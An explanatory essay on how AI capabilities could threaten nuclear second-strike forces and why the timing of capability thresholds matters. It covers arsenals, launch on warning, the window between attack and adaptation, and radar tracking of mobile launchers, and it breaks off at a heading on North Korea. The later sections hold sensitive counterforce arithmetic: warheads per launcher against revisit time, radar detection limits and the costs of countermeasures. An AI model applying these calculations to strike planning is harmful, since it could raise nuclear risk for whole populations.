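# AI capabilities that could undermine nuclear deterrence, and why their timing matters

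## Nuclear deterrence and the forces meant to survive a first strike

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. A government considering a strike on a nuclear-armed rival must weigh what it hopes to gain against what the rival could do in return, and if the rival could destroy its cities, hardly any gain would justify the attack. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and five of them (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) hold about 95 per cent of the usable warheads.

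Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. If the first salvo can destroy the weapons meant for retaliation, the threat to retaliate is empty, and the attacker has a reason to strike quickly. When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, each can ruin the other no matter who shoots first. Cold War strategists called this mutual assured destruction. Geist and Lohn (2018), in the RAND Corporation study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe it as a condition rather than a strategy, one that both superpowers accepted grudgingly and hoped to escape.

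Deterrence leaves plenty of room for pressure and even for war. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed how far it constrains states on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet there is a limit to what the United States can force on Russia, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation on the matters it cares about most. If Russia lost its ability to retaliate, that limit would disappear.

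A state's total number of warheads is a poor guide to how many would survive a first strike. If one state has 1,000 warheads in a dozen known depots and another has 100, half of them on a submarine that nobody can find, a surprise attack might leave the first with none and the second with fifty. Analysts dispute how many surviving warheads are needed for deterrence (President Donald Trump put the need at "about ten" in November 2026), but the number that would survive is always what matters. Retaliation also doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack. Geist and Lohn quote Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, who reckoned that five per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, though reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five.

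### How each kind of weapon survives

Silos are hardened underground launch tubes in known locations. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one, and that silo missiles react faster than any others and have the communications that are hardest to disrupt. Silos are vulnerable because many modern missiles carry several warheads that fly to separate targets, so one attacking missile can threaten as many as ten silos. If each silo missile also carries several warheads, whoever fires first gains a large advantage by destroying more warheads than it uses. The United States now loads a single warhead on each of its 400 silo missiles, so an attacker must use at least one warhead for every one it destroys.

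Bombers on a runway are easy to photograph and easy to damage, so they survive by taking off in time or by scattering over many airfields. When they do neither, they are very exposed, even to non-nuclear weapons. Russia had around 67 long-range nuclear bombers before 2025 and about 60 after Ukrainian drones attacked them on the ground.

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries and fires a nuclear missile. Crews hide it under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and move it often. It isn't built to withstand a strike, so an attacker who knew its current position could easily destroy it. Russia and China both rely on such trucks. The United States never fielded them on its roads, which Winter-Levy attributes to politics, because Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven past them.

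Most analysts consider the ballistic missile submarine the weapon most likely to survive a first strike. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so hunters depend mainly on sound, and the newest submarines make very little. Missing one submarine would also hurt an attacker more than missing any other single target. Winter-Levy speaks of as many as 200 warheads on one boat, which looks high for present loadings. An American boat has 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, or 80 to 100 in total. Even 80 warheads would be a catastrophe for any country they hit.

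### National arsenals after New START

The standard public estimates come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They estimated that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed, meaning they were on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

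| State | Usable warheads | Deployed | Ballistic missile submarines | Other long-range nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14, about 2 in long maintenance | 400 silo missiles, 65 bombers |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13, about 2 in refit | 324 silo and mobile missiles, 60 bombers |
| China | 620 | perhaps 34 | 6 | 475 silo and mobile launchers, 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4, 1 in overhaul | 50 fighter aircraft with cruise missiles |
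| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4, 1 in overhaul | none |

The five states rely on quite different mixes of forces. The United States keeps more than half of its deployed warheads, about 970, on submarines. Russia has more warheads on land-based missiles (about 890) than at sea (about 700), and most of its land-based launchers belong to two missile families that come in both silo and mobile versions. Britain keeps all of its warheads on submarines, and France keeps nearly all of its warheads there.

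China is harder to classify because its forces are changing so fast. It now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, including 320 in new silos, but in its latest assessment the US Defense Department said only that China had loaded more than 100 of those silos. Kristensen and Korda think China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from the missiles. A few warheads may now be on mobile launchers during exercises or on submarine patrols, and the figure of 34 in the table is a guess at their number.

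These estimates are also less certain than they were a year ago. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range weapons each (Drozdenko, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, 2026). The table does not match that limit exactly because the treaty counted each bomber as one weapon whatever it carried, and the table includes American short-range bombs in Europe. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the central limits while the two sides worked out a successor (Kimball, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, Arms Control Association, 2026).

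The expiry affects survivability because outsiders no longer have the official declarations they relied on for their counts, and because both countries can now load more warheads on missiles they already have. The United States keeps about 1,930 warheads in reserve, including 400 of a type that fits its silo missiles. Loading warheads enlarges a force much faster than building submarines, but extra warheads on a vulnerable missile add little to a country's ability to strike back.

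Diplomacy has not produced new limits on nuclear weapons. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds yet to speak of renewed arms control talks, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

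### Launch on warning, peacetime and crisis

A state can also save its missiles from destruction by firing them in retaliation after it detects an attack but before the first warhead arrives, which is called launch on warning. Satellites detect the heat of the launches, ground radars confirm the missiles' tracks, and the leader then decides whether to fire. Russia and the United States both require these two independent kinds of detection because they cannot recall a missile launched on a false alarm.

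A country under nuclear attack has little time to respond. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour. By Pimpale's figures, a missile launched on a low trajectory from a submarine close to the coast could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. China also appears to be building an early-warning system. The US Defense Department reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are kept on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian and American.

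How much of an arsenal would survive a first strike depends heavily on when the strike comes. In peacetime, most mobile launchers are in garrison, in buildings whose locations a rival can learn in advance. Some submarines are in port, where they are easy to find, and bombers are parked on runways with their weapons stored nearby. Britain is the clearest example. One of its four submarines is in overhaul and normally one is at sea, carrying about 40 warheads, so on an ordinary day the country's ability to retaliate depends on that one submarine.

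In a crisis, launchers leave their garrisons, every submarine that can sail goes to sea, and bombers spread out to other airfields. China would take warheads out of storage and mount them on missiles. Its rocket force now practises part of this. Some units rotate through periods of heightened readiness and drill launching before enemy missiles arrive.

An attacker would therefore have by far its best odds if it struck outside a crisis, while the other side's forces were in their bases. But that is also when a leader has the least reason to risk nuclear war, and preparations for such a large attack might well be visible enough to make the other side disperse its forces. States also cannot simply keep their forces dispersed all the time. Britain has had to lengthen its submarine patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 in recent years, and the strain may have contributed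 to accidents and operating errors.

### Three routes to defeating retaliation

Lalwani gave 80,000 Hours three ways a state could undermine a rival's second-strike capability. It could destroy the whole arsenal in a disarming first strike, which would require locating every weapon, including the submarines and mobile launchers. It could disable nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, procedures and communications a state uses to detect an attack and order its forces to fire. The surviving weapons would then never receive the order, though retaliation could still go ahead if the victim had arranged for it to happen automatically. Or the state could build missile defences good enough that the rival's threat to retaliate no longer deters it.

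An attacker can combine these routes, which is more worrying than any one route alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that a first strike destroys 90 per cent of a rival's 1,000 warheads, leaving 100. If the order to fire fails to reach half of those, 50 are launched, and defences that stop 80 per cent let through only 10, even though no single step is close to perfect. Pimpale likewise argues that the stronger missile defence is, the less thorough the first strike has to be.

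The multiplication overstates the attacker's chances, though, because it treats each warhead's survival as independent, when warheads on the same submarine survive or are destroyed together. Missing a single submarine could leave 80 warheads intact, so the average number of survivors is not much use to the attacker.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things that an attacker must achieve simultaneously:

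- prevent launch on warning, with weapons that arrive very fast or by disabling the warning system;
- track every submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes;
- locate every mobile launcher for long enough to hit it;
- destroy all the silos;
- intercept the missiles that survive;
- overcome the taboo on nuclear use, at a time when planners expected the fallout alone from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions.

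This list should also include bombers, at least for an attack on the United States, Russia or France. The last item differs from the others because it concerns what a leader is willing to do. The other items interfere with one another, because a strike on any one target warns the rest. The attacker therefore has to complete the whole operation in the minutes before the victim can decide and respond.

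A disarming first strike is so hard because it must destroy every target. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying any given submarine, far higher than anyone publicly credits any navy with, and the rival has ten at sea. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. With 100 mobile launchers and a 99 per cent chance against each, the probability of destroying them all is about 37 per cent. In practice, failures would tend to occur together, because one good decoy or one wrong assumption in the tracking software would spare many targets. That makes complete success somewhat more likely than these calculations suggest, but it also means that a failed strike would leave considerably more targets intact.

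AI matters here because threatening these forces is largely a problem of information and cost. Finding submarines and trucks means picking faint signals out of enormous amounts of sensor data, a task that suits machine learning, and AI systems that find software flaws might help against command networks. Pimpale argues that the technical requirements have remained a barrier because meeting them was too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building the necessary hardware by a factor of ten. Militaries are also adding AI to their own conventional and nuclear command systems, and Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that this will leave leaders less time for judgment. According to SIPRI, AI's nuclear uses are probably limited for now to support work such as maintenance and training. However, Geist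 and Lohn thought that a tracking system need only be perceived as capable to be destabilizing, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does, since a rival that fears losing its forces soon has reason to make them ready to launch faster now.

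## What makes a capability threshold sensitive to timing

A capability threshold is sensitive to timing when its strategic effect depends on how long one side has the capability before its rivals match or counter it. If a state learns to locate every mobile launcher that a rival owns, that knowledge may be worth more than a thousand extra warheads until the rival builds decoys and digs more tunnels, after which it could be worth very little. A second-strike capability is much less sensitive to timing, because a state that puts fifty warheads on a submarine nobody can find has a deterrent whether its rival did the same ten years earlier or does so ten years later.

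Most military uses of AI don't involve a threshold. A state that gets better maintenance or cheaper drones six months late is somewhat weaker for those six months. Attacks on nuclear forces can involve one, because the attacker needs to destroy nearly all of the targets. If better tracking raises the chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers from 95 per cent to 99.9, and the chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all rises from less than 1 per cent to about 90.

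The threshold depends partly on politics. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought to 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. The damage limitation school, whose view has long been US policy, sees an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A president who held the damage limitation view would reach the threshold with a noticeably worse tracking system.

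Benchmark scores are a poor guide to any of this. A benchmark tests a model on a fixed set of tasks, but finding launchers also takes satellites, weapons, trained crews and an opponent who keeps behaving as expected. Scores can also rise smoothly past a point where the military effect jumps. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, gives planning as an example. Some military moves are traps that look attractive and turn bad only several decisions later. If only one side's AI can reliably look further ahead than that, that side can set traps its opponent has no way to avoid, even though one extra step of foresight might barely change the AI's benchmark score.

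Some thresholds exist only in a rival's beliefs, as when a government wrongly thinks that a tracking system works, a danger that Geist and Lohn raised. The timing of such a threshold depends on intelligence reports and speeches and has little to do with engineering. A government can also fail to recognize a real threshold. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how US aircraft fitted with paper filters detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test, but some senior officials refused to believe the evidence. According to the essay, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. A state could therefore be well past a threshold before its rival finds out, or its rival could panic when the state is nowhere near one.

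### Where the claim about months comes from

Two widely read pieces did much to spread the argument that, if AI progresses rapidly, even a small initial lead could give a country a decisive advantage over its competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Pruet and colleagues cite both for this argument.

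Aschenbrenner applies this to nuclear weapons. According to Goldstein and Salib's summary in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), he expects superintelligent AI to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. Someone would have to manufacture those drones and get them close to the weapons, so a lead of only months would be enough only if AI sped up factories as much as it sped up research.

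*AI 2027* raises the prospect that a six-month lead could be enough to disarm an opponent. A scenario can show that a chain of events is internally consistent, but it isn't evidence that six months would be enough.

In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and thought that a lead of that size "really matters" for national security. Chhabra's example was cyber capability, where a short lead is most likely to matter because software attacks don't have to be built in a factory.

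*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, is the most direct treatment of nuclear weapons among several relevant essays that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written in 2026. Amodei is not "totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold against what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike submarines, run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure, or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. In the footnotes, he urges nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents more secure, warns them not to assume that these measures will work, and adds that differing assessments of whether deterrence still holds could themselves be destabilizing. That last risk would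 exist even if every submarine stayed hidden, because it depends on what states believe.

In June, Amodei made a starker comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The essay doesn't discuss whether a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would survive such a gap. The comparison leaves out that problem too, because medieval swordsmen could not destroy the Marines' home cities.

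In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If that is right, one country's lead of a given number of months over another now means a larger gap in capability. If progress is twice as fast, for example, a six-month lead is as large a gap as a one-year lead used to be.

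In *The Race to What?*, a newsletter reply to the September essay, Bauschard (2026) asks what all these claims leave open: which capabilities the leader is ahead on, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination.

### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the case that a few months could be decisive needs all of the following to be true.

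1. AI makes some essential part of a rival's retaliation defeatable.
2. The ability arrives abruptly.
3. One state has it alone for months.
4. That state can put it to use within those months.
5. The rival cannot restore its forces' survivability in time.
6. The leading state would exploit the advantage, or the rival fears that it would.

Modest doubts about each step add up. Someone who gives each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument about a 26 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, the figure falls below 2 per cent. Still, a 26 per cent chance of losing nuclear deterrence is not small.

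One objection is that physics may make it impossible for an attacker to prevent retaliation. Seawater scrambles the faint sounds that a submarine makes, and Winter-Levy notes that some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy them. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons are old, simple technology with no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. Edward Geist of RAND argues that some of the search problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't sure he would go that far. The objection would still matter if it held only for submarines, because an attacker who can destroy mobile launchers and silos but not submarines hasn't disarmed a country that has submarines at sea.

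People who regard AI as a normal technology reject the premise that such capabilities will arrive abruptly. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose historical work suggests that broadly useful technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread through a society, and that a state's capacity to absorb them often matters more than being first to invent them. Amodei's report of faster progress is evidence for the premise, but only for models, because the military systems around a model can improve slowly even when the model improves abruptly.

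Whether one state would have the ability alone depends on how closely its rivals follow and whether they can steal its model weights. Pruet and colleagues observe that mathematics, coding, writing and other skills have tended to improve together in leading models. If that continues, the first group to pass one threshold will be the first to pass many. A state trying to counter missiles on submarines, on trucks and in silos at the same time would need that kind of broad lead.

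One objection is that the leader may not be able to deploy the capability in time, because someone must first test the system, build any hardware it needs and persuade commanders to trust it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it.

Decoys, dispersal and other countermeasures could weaken the premise that the rival can't recover in time. The Modern War Institute essay expects AI to help the hiding side as well as the searching side, for instance by steering underwater drones that behave like a missile submarine.

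The two alternatives in the last premise have very different requirements. For a leader to exploit the advantage successfully, the five earlier premises must be true, and the leader must be willing to risk the country on them. A rival only has to believe those premises, or think them likely enough, to be afraid. The technical objections therefore cannot calm a crisis unless the rival's government accepts them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this fear. Under this theory, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They would attack AI projects instead of missiles, before anyone had a usable capability.

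### The window between two speeds

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is how two speeds compare. One is how quickly, in calendar months or years, AI progress turns into military advantage. The other is how quickly the states under threat adapt. If advantage comes first, a window of vulnerability opens. That could happen because AI is advancing extremely fast, or just because a government is slow to respond for bureaucratic or political reasons. Winter-Levy left the comparison in words, but it is easy to write down:

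window = R − F

Here F is the number of months until the leading state has a usable capability, and R is the number of months until the rival has restored the survivability of its own forces, both counted from the day the leading state has the model. If R is less than or equal to F, there is no window.

Two cases with invented figures show how much the length of the window depends on the kind of capability. In the first, the leading state already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and a new model can go through all of them. Adapting and testing the software takes three months (F = 3). The rival finds out late and needs nine months in all to deploy decoys and change how its launchers move (R = 9), so the window is six months.

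In the other case, the model designs a new constellation of satellites carrying synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. Building and launching the satellites takes four years (F = 48). The rival watches the launches and has its countermeasures ready in two years (R = 24). R − F is −24, so the rival would be ready two years before the constellation was complete.

Visibility explains much of the difference. Winter-Levy notes that other states may not notice when one state becomes far better at analysing data it already collects. They would certainly notice a build-up of ocean sensors or missile defences. New hardware therefore tends to hurt the leading state twice, because it lengthens F and gives the rival an early start that shortens R. Research may be well hidden, however, and Pruet and colleagues think an important advance inside a small datacenter could be essentially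 impossible to see from outside.

The six-month window in the software case disappears if testing takes six months instead of three and the rival recovers in six instead of nine. Errors of three months would not be unusual in a military programme. The leading state can estimate F from its own work, but R depends on what the rival is doing in secret, and the leader would mistake good decoys for real launchers. A president who attacked in month six, believing that R was nine, would hit many decoys if the rival had recovered in month five. The Modern War Institute essay argues more generally that decisive advantages in the contest between hiders and finders may be fleeting and hard to assess while they last.

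The window also depends on how the leading state intends to use its advantage. A surprise attack requires secrecy until it begins, but blackmail works only if the victim believes that its forces are exposed. Once the victim believes this, it has a strong reason to disperse them immediately. A state that wants concessions rather than war may therefore have much less time than the formula suggests.

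The formula has no term for the lead, the time by which one country reaches a given AI capability before another, because a rival's launchers don't become harder to find when it obtains an equally good model. If two states can each locate the other's launchers, both are vulnerable and each has a reason to shoot first. A rival closes the window by making its forces survivable again, and the lead matters only to the extent that the rival needs advanced AI to do that.

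Amodei argues that only a country with comparably powerful AI will be able to defend itself against AI-enabled weapons, and he worries that the leader's advantage could keep growing because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He was writing about drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, not about hiding missiles. Winter-Levy, who was writing about missile forces, thinks instead that many of the defences are cheap and fairly simple, such as driving launchers faster or multiplying the places an attacker has to search.

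Suppose the lead is six months. If the rival must wait for an equivalent model and then spend three months designing and installing defences, R is nine months, and each extra month of lead adds a month to the window. If the rival can instead defend itself within four months by using netting and more movement, R is four months however long the lead lasts, and with F at three months the window shrinks to one month. This second case looks more plausible for mobile launchers. Amodei's version, in which the rival has to wait for an equivalent model, is harder to dismiss for networks under attack by AI that finds software flaws, because the defender may need equally good AI to find and fix those flaws first.

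R can also be very long. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century's worth at the old pace. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of detecting it would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of its service life. R would be decades if the only remedy were a new submarine design, but far shorter if new patrol areas or decoys were enough.

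### Gradual, abrupt and uneven progress

Pruet and colleagues reduce the problem to two countries to show why the pace of change matters even before anyone has a usable weapon. One country leads in AI capabilities that matter for strategic advantage, and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind, and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait.

If AI improves gradually as countries put more resources into it, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and wouldn't suffer unacceptable harm by waiting. If a modest increase in resources instead brings a sudden jump in capability, the first country to make that jump may gain a decisive advantage. Waiting could then harm the weaker country more than launching a pre-emptive attack would, so it has a stronger incentive to strike. In both cases, the leader wants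 to preserve its lead, because AI is valuable to it even without a military motive.

A simplified version of the weaker country's calculation shows why timing matters. Let p be the chance that the leader gains and uses a decisive advantage before the weaker country can adapt, D the damage that would follow, and C the loss from attacking now, including retaliation. Attacking looks better than waiting when p × D is greater than C. Suppose D is 100 and C is 30, in arbitrary units. If p is 5 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 5, and the weaker country waits. If it expects the leader's advantage to arrive suddenly enough to raise p to 50 per cent, the expected loss is 50, and it has a reason to attack.

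Pruet and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, which they call spiky AI, where systems have extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as cyber-security. For nuclear forces, this may be the most realistic of the three cases. A state could become able to disrupt a rival's command networks well before it could find the rival's submarines. Until then, it would have an advantage against one part of the rival's deterrent but no safe way to exploit it, since crews at sea might retaliate on standing instructions. The rival might still be frightened because it wouldn't know how far the state's abilities extended.

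The two-country model leaves out an important option. A country that is behind in AI can also spend its money on protecting its own forces, which lowers p without starting a war. The paper does recognise that a state is less likely to strike pre-emptively if it believes it can develop a response before the danger arrives. Convincing governments that R is short could therefore prevent a war, even if the estimate is never tested. However, the paper finds present uncertainty about AI too wide to support such forecasts, and it declines to predict when any capability will arrive.

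### What losing the race would cost

Goldstein and Salib argue that how much a country should fear losing the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives the race. AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the first country to have it will not rule the world, but it would still gain a great deal. Nuclear threats aren't credible in disputes where the threatening state has little at stake, which is why the American arsenal didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A country with AGI could win proxy wars and might start more of them. If the United States came second, it would lose "the power to police the globe" and would probably be unable to prevent Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

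If AGI does threaten deterrence, the danger is grave whoever wins. A state that became the only one with a working arsenal could demand tribute from other countries or annex them. Its rivals would foresee this and take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate. They might give more people the authority to launch, or build dead-hand systems, which fire automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop them. A weak state could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil in the hope of causing a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could stop. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI could defeat a modern arsenal, and say this is what governments most need to find out.

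A government would probably face a less clear-cut choice than these two possibilities suggest. Deterrence could weaken without collapsing, so that a leader expects to lose five cities instead of fifty, or it could fail for six months and then recover. Most of the argument over months concerns that temporary failure. Several of the desperate measures are quick. A new class of submarine takes decades, but a president can delegate launch authority with an order. A frightened government might therefore end its vulnerability within weeks, but live afterwards with a much higher risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

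## Finding mobile missile launchers

A short lead in AI seems likely to expose mobile launchers before other hidden weapons. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that tracking becomes critical only once the defender has raised its alert level and sent the launchers out, because most of them are in garrison in peacetime. The attacker then has to detect an object, identify it as a launcher rather than an ordinary truck, track it as it moves, and hit it before it gets away.

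A system can be very good at one of these jobs and useless at the next. For example, a satellite might find every launcher in a province, but if the next pass comes forty minutes later, the launchers can move in the meantime, leaving the attacker with only their old positions.

### How far a launcher can get

A truck that drives at speed v for a time t ends up no more than v × t from where it started, so the area to search is at most

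area = π × (v × t)²

If a launcher travels at 20 km/h, the speed limit on the lowest grade of Chinese road in hilly country, then an hour after the last sighting it could be anywhere in about 1,260 square kilometres, a bit less than the area of Greater London. After five minutes, the area is about 9 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, so looking twelve times as often makes it 144 times smaller. This is why so much of the debate is about revisit time, the gap between one look and the next.

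The last column of the table shows how many warheads it would take to cover the whole area. The calculation uses two assumptions from *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, by the Tsinghua University arms control scholar Li Bin (2007). A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within about 2.9 kilometres, and each warhead accounts for about 16.5 square kilometres because the circles of destruction have to overlap.

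| Minutes since last sighting | Farthest distance | Area | Warheads to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 km | 9 km² | 1 |
| 14 | 4.7 km | 68 km² | 4 |
| 30 | 10 km | 314 km² | 19 |
| 60 | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 76 |

Besides revisit time, the delay includes the time needed to process the image, order the strike and fly the weapon to the target. Li allows 14 minutes for the flight of a missile launched from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, give 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles in general, and hours for cruise missiles.

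Suppose an attacker decides instantly to fire, the missile's flight takes 14 minutes, and a satellite passes every five minutes. At worst, the sighting is 19 minutes old on impact, and the attacker needs about eight warheads per launcher. With a pass every minute, the attacker needs five warheads. Continuous tracking reduces that only to four, because the truck keeps driving while the missile is in the air. To need fewer, the attacker would have to update the missile in flight. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the link or divert the warhead. A ballistic missile's warheads also cannot manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch.

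An attacker needs fewer warheads if the launcher has to stay on roads. Using China's average road density of 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre, Li calculated how many warheads would cover only the roads inside the circle. For a launcher driving at 20 km/h for 14 minutes, the number falls from four to two. On a single mountain road with no turnings, the stretch to cover grows in proportion to time rather than time squared, so after an hour seven warheads would be enough, compared with 76 for the whole circle. But China has built many roads since Li's figures, and every new junction gives the driver more possible routes.

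The number of warheads needed also rises with the square of the launcher's speed. Li estimates that destroying a launcher moving at 40 km/h takes 8 to 16 warheads, depending on how dense the roads are. At 90 km/h it takes 40 to 80, though Li thought that speed would be technically challenging for such a heavy truck.

Li concluded that mobility alone would not protect a Chinese force of twenty launchers, because even at 16 warheads per launcher an attacker would need only 320, and the United States then had 1,632 warheads of that type deployed. At the same rate, attacking a hundred launchers would take 1,600 warheads, close to everything the United States now has deployed, and would leave almost nothing for China's silos or for Russia.

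### What radar satellites can detect

Ordinary photographic satellites can't keep up this kind of watch because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that both conditions are met during about 30 per cent of all hours over land. Using a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases, they found that all four were observable at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

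Radar has neither problem, and it works in two modes. Synthetic aperture radar makes images of stationary objects. Moving-target radar uses the Doppler effect, since pulses return from a moving truck at a slightly different frequency than from the ground. This is hard to do from orbit because the satellite's own speed shifts the frequency far more than the truck's does.

In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a constellation of 21 large radar satellites. According to Fetter and Sankaran, it would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about the same amount to operate for twenty years. The satellites could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40 per cent of the time and, on the most optimistic assumptions, tracked fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Imaging an area 75 per cent of the time would have required 88 satellites.

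Li's model also has 21 satellites, orbiting at 1,000 kilometres. They can detect an ordinary launcher up to 2,800 kilometres away if it is moving towards or away from the radar at more than 2.4 km/h. In theory, the satellites cover the ground almost continuously, with each one observing a given spot for about 13 minutes before the next takes over.

Buildings, hills and trees beside a road make it much harder for a radar satellite to detect a launcher. If the launcher drives three metres from a row of three-storey buildings, they block the beam until the satellite is 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the radar can't detect the launcher because the reflection from the ground swamps the signal. That leaves roughly a one in four chance of detection. Hills on both sides of the road are about as bad, and an avenue of trees leaves almost no chance.

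A launcher also disappears from the screen whenever it drives at right angles to the beam, typically for 36 to 100 seconds. It travels only 200 to 560 metres in that time. This hardly matters on an empty road, but at a busy junction the operator can't tell which of the vehicles that reappear is the launcher.

Li then asked what would happen if China put the truck inside a flat-sided metal box that deflects radar. Cutting the radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar, from 10 square metres to 2 raises the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50. At 0.2 square metres the number is 200, and at the theoretical limit of 0.01 it is 2,139. Li considered such constellations too costly. That was reasonable in 2007, but the argument is much weaker now that SpaceX alone runs thousands of satellites. SpaceX's satellites do, however, carry communications equipment and not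 large radars.

The fullest public model of tracking mobile launchers with space radar is *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT. MacDonald designed several satellite constellations, ran repeated random trials to estimate how often each would detect launchers, and used the results to simulate attacks on a peer and on a weaker adversary. In the model, tracking required at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and judged it unlikely that space radar would meaningfully undermine mobile missiles.

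That judgement could go out of date, most obviously because satellite prices are falling. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, whereas the Congressional Budget Office expected each extra one to cost about $1 billion. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these small radars search about one-hundredth as much ground per orbit. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the price of searching a square kilometre has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. A swarm does allow more frequent searches, because one of its satellites is nearly always about to pass overhead. And if AI cut hardware costs tenfold, as Pimpale thinks it could, MacDonald's figure of a few hundred billion dollars would fall to a few tens of billions, which a superpower could afford.

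### North Korea as the easier case

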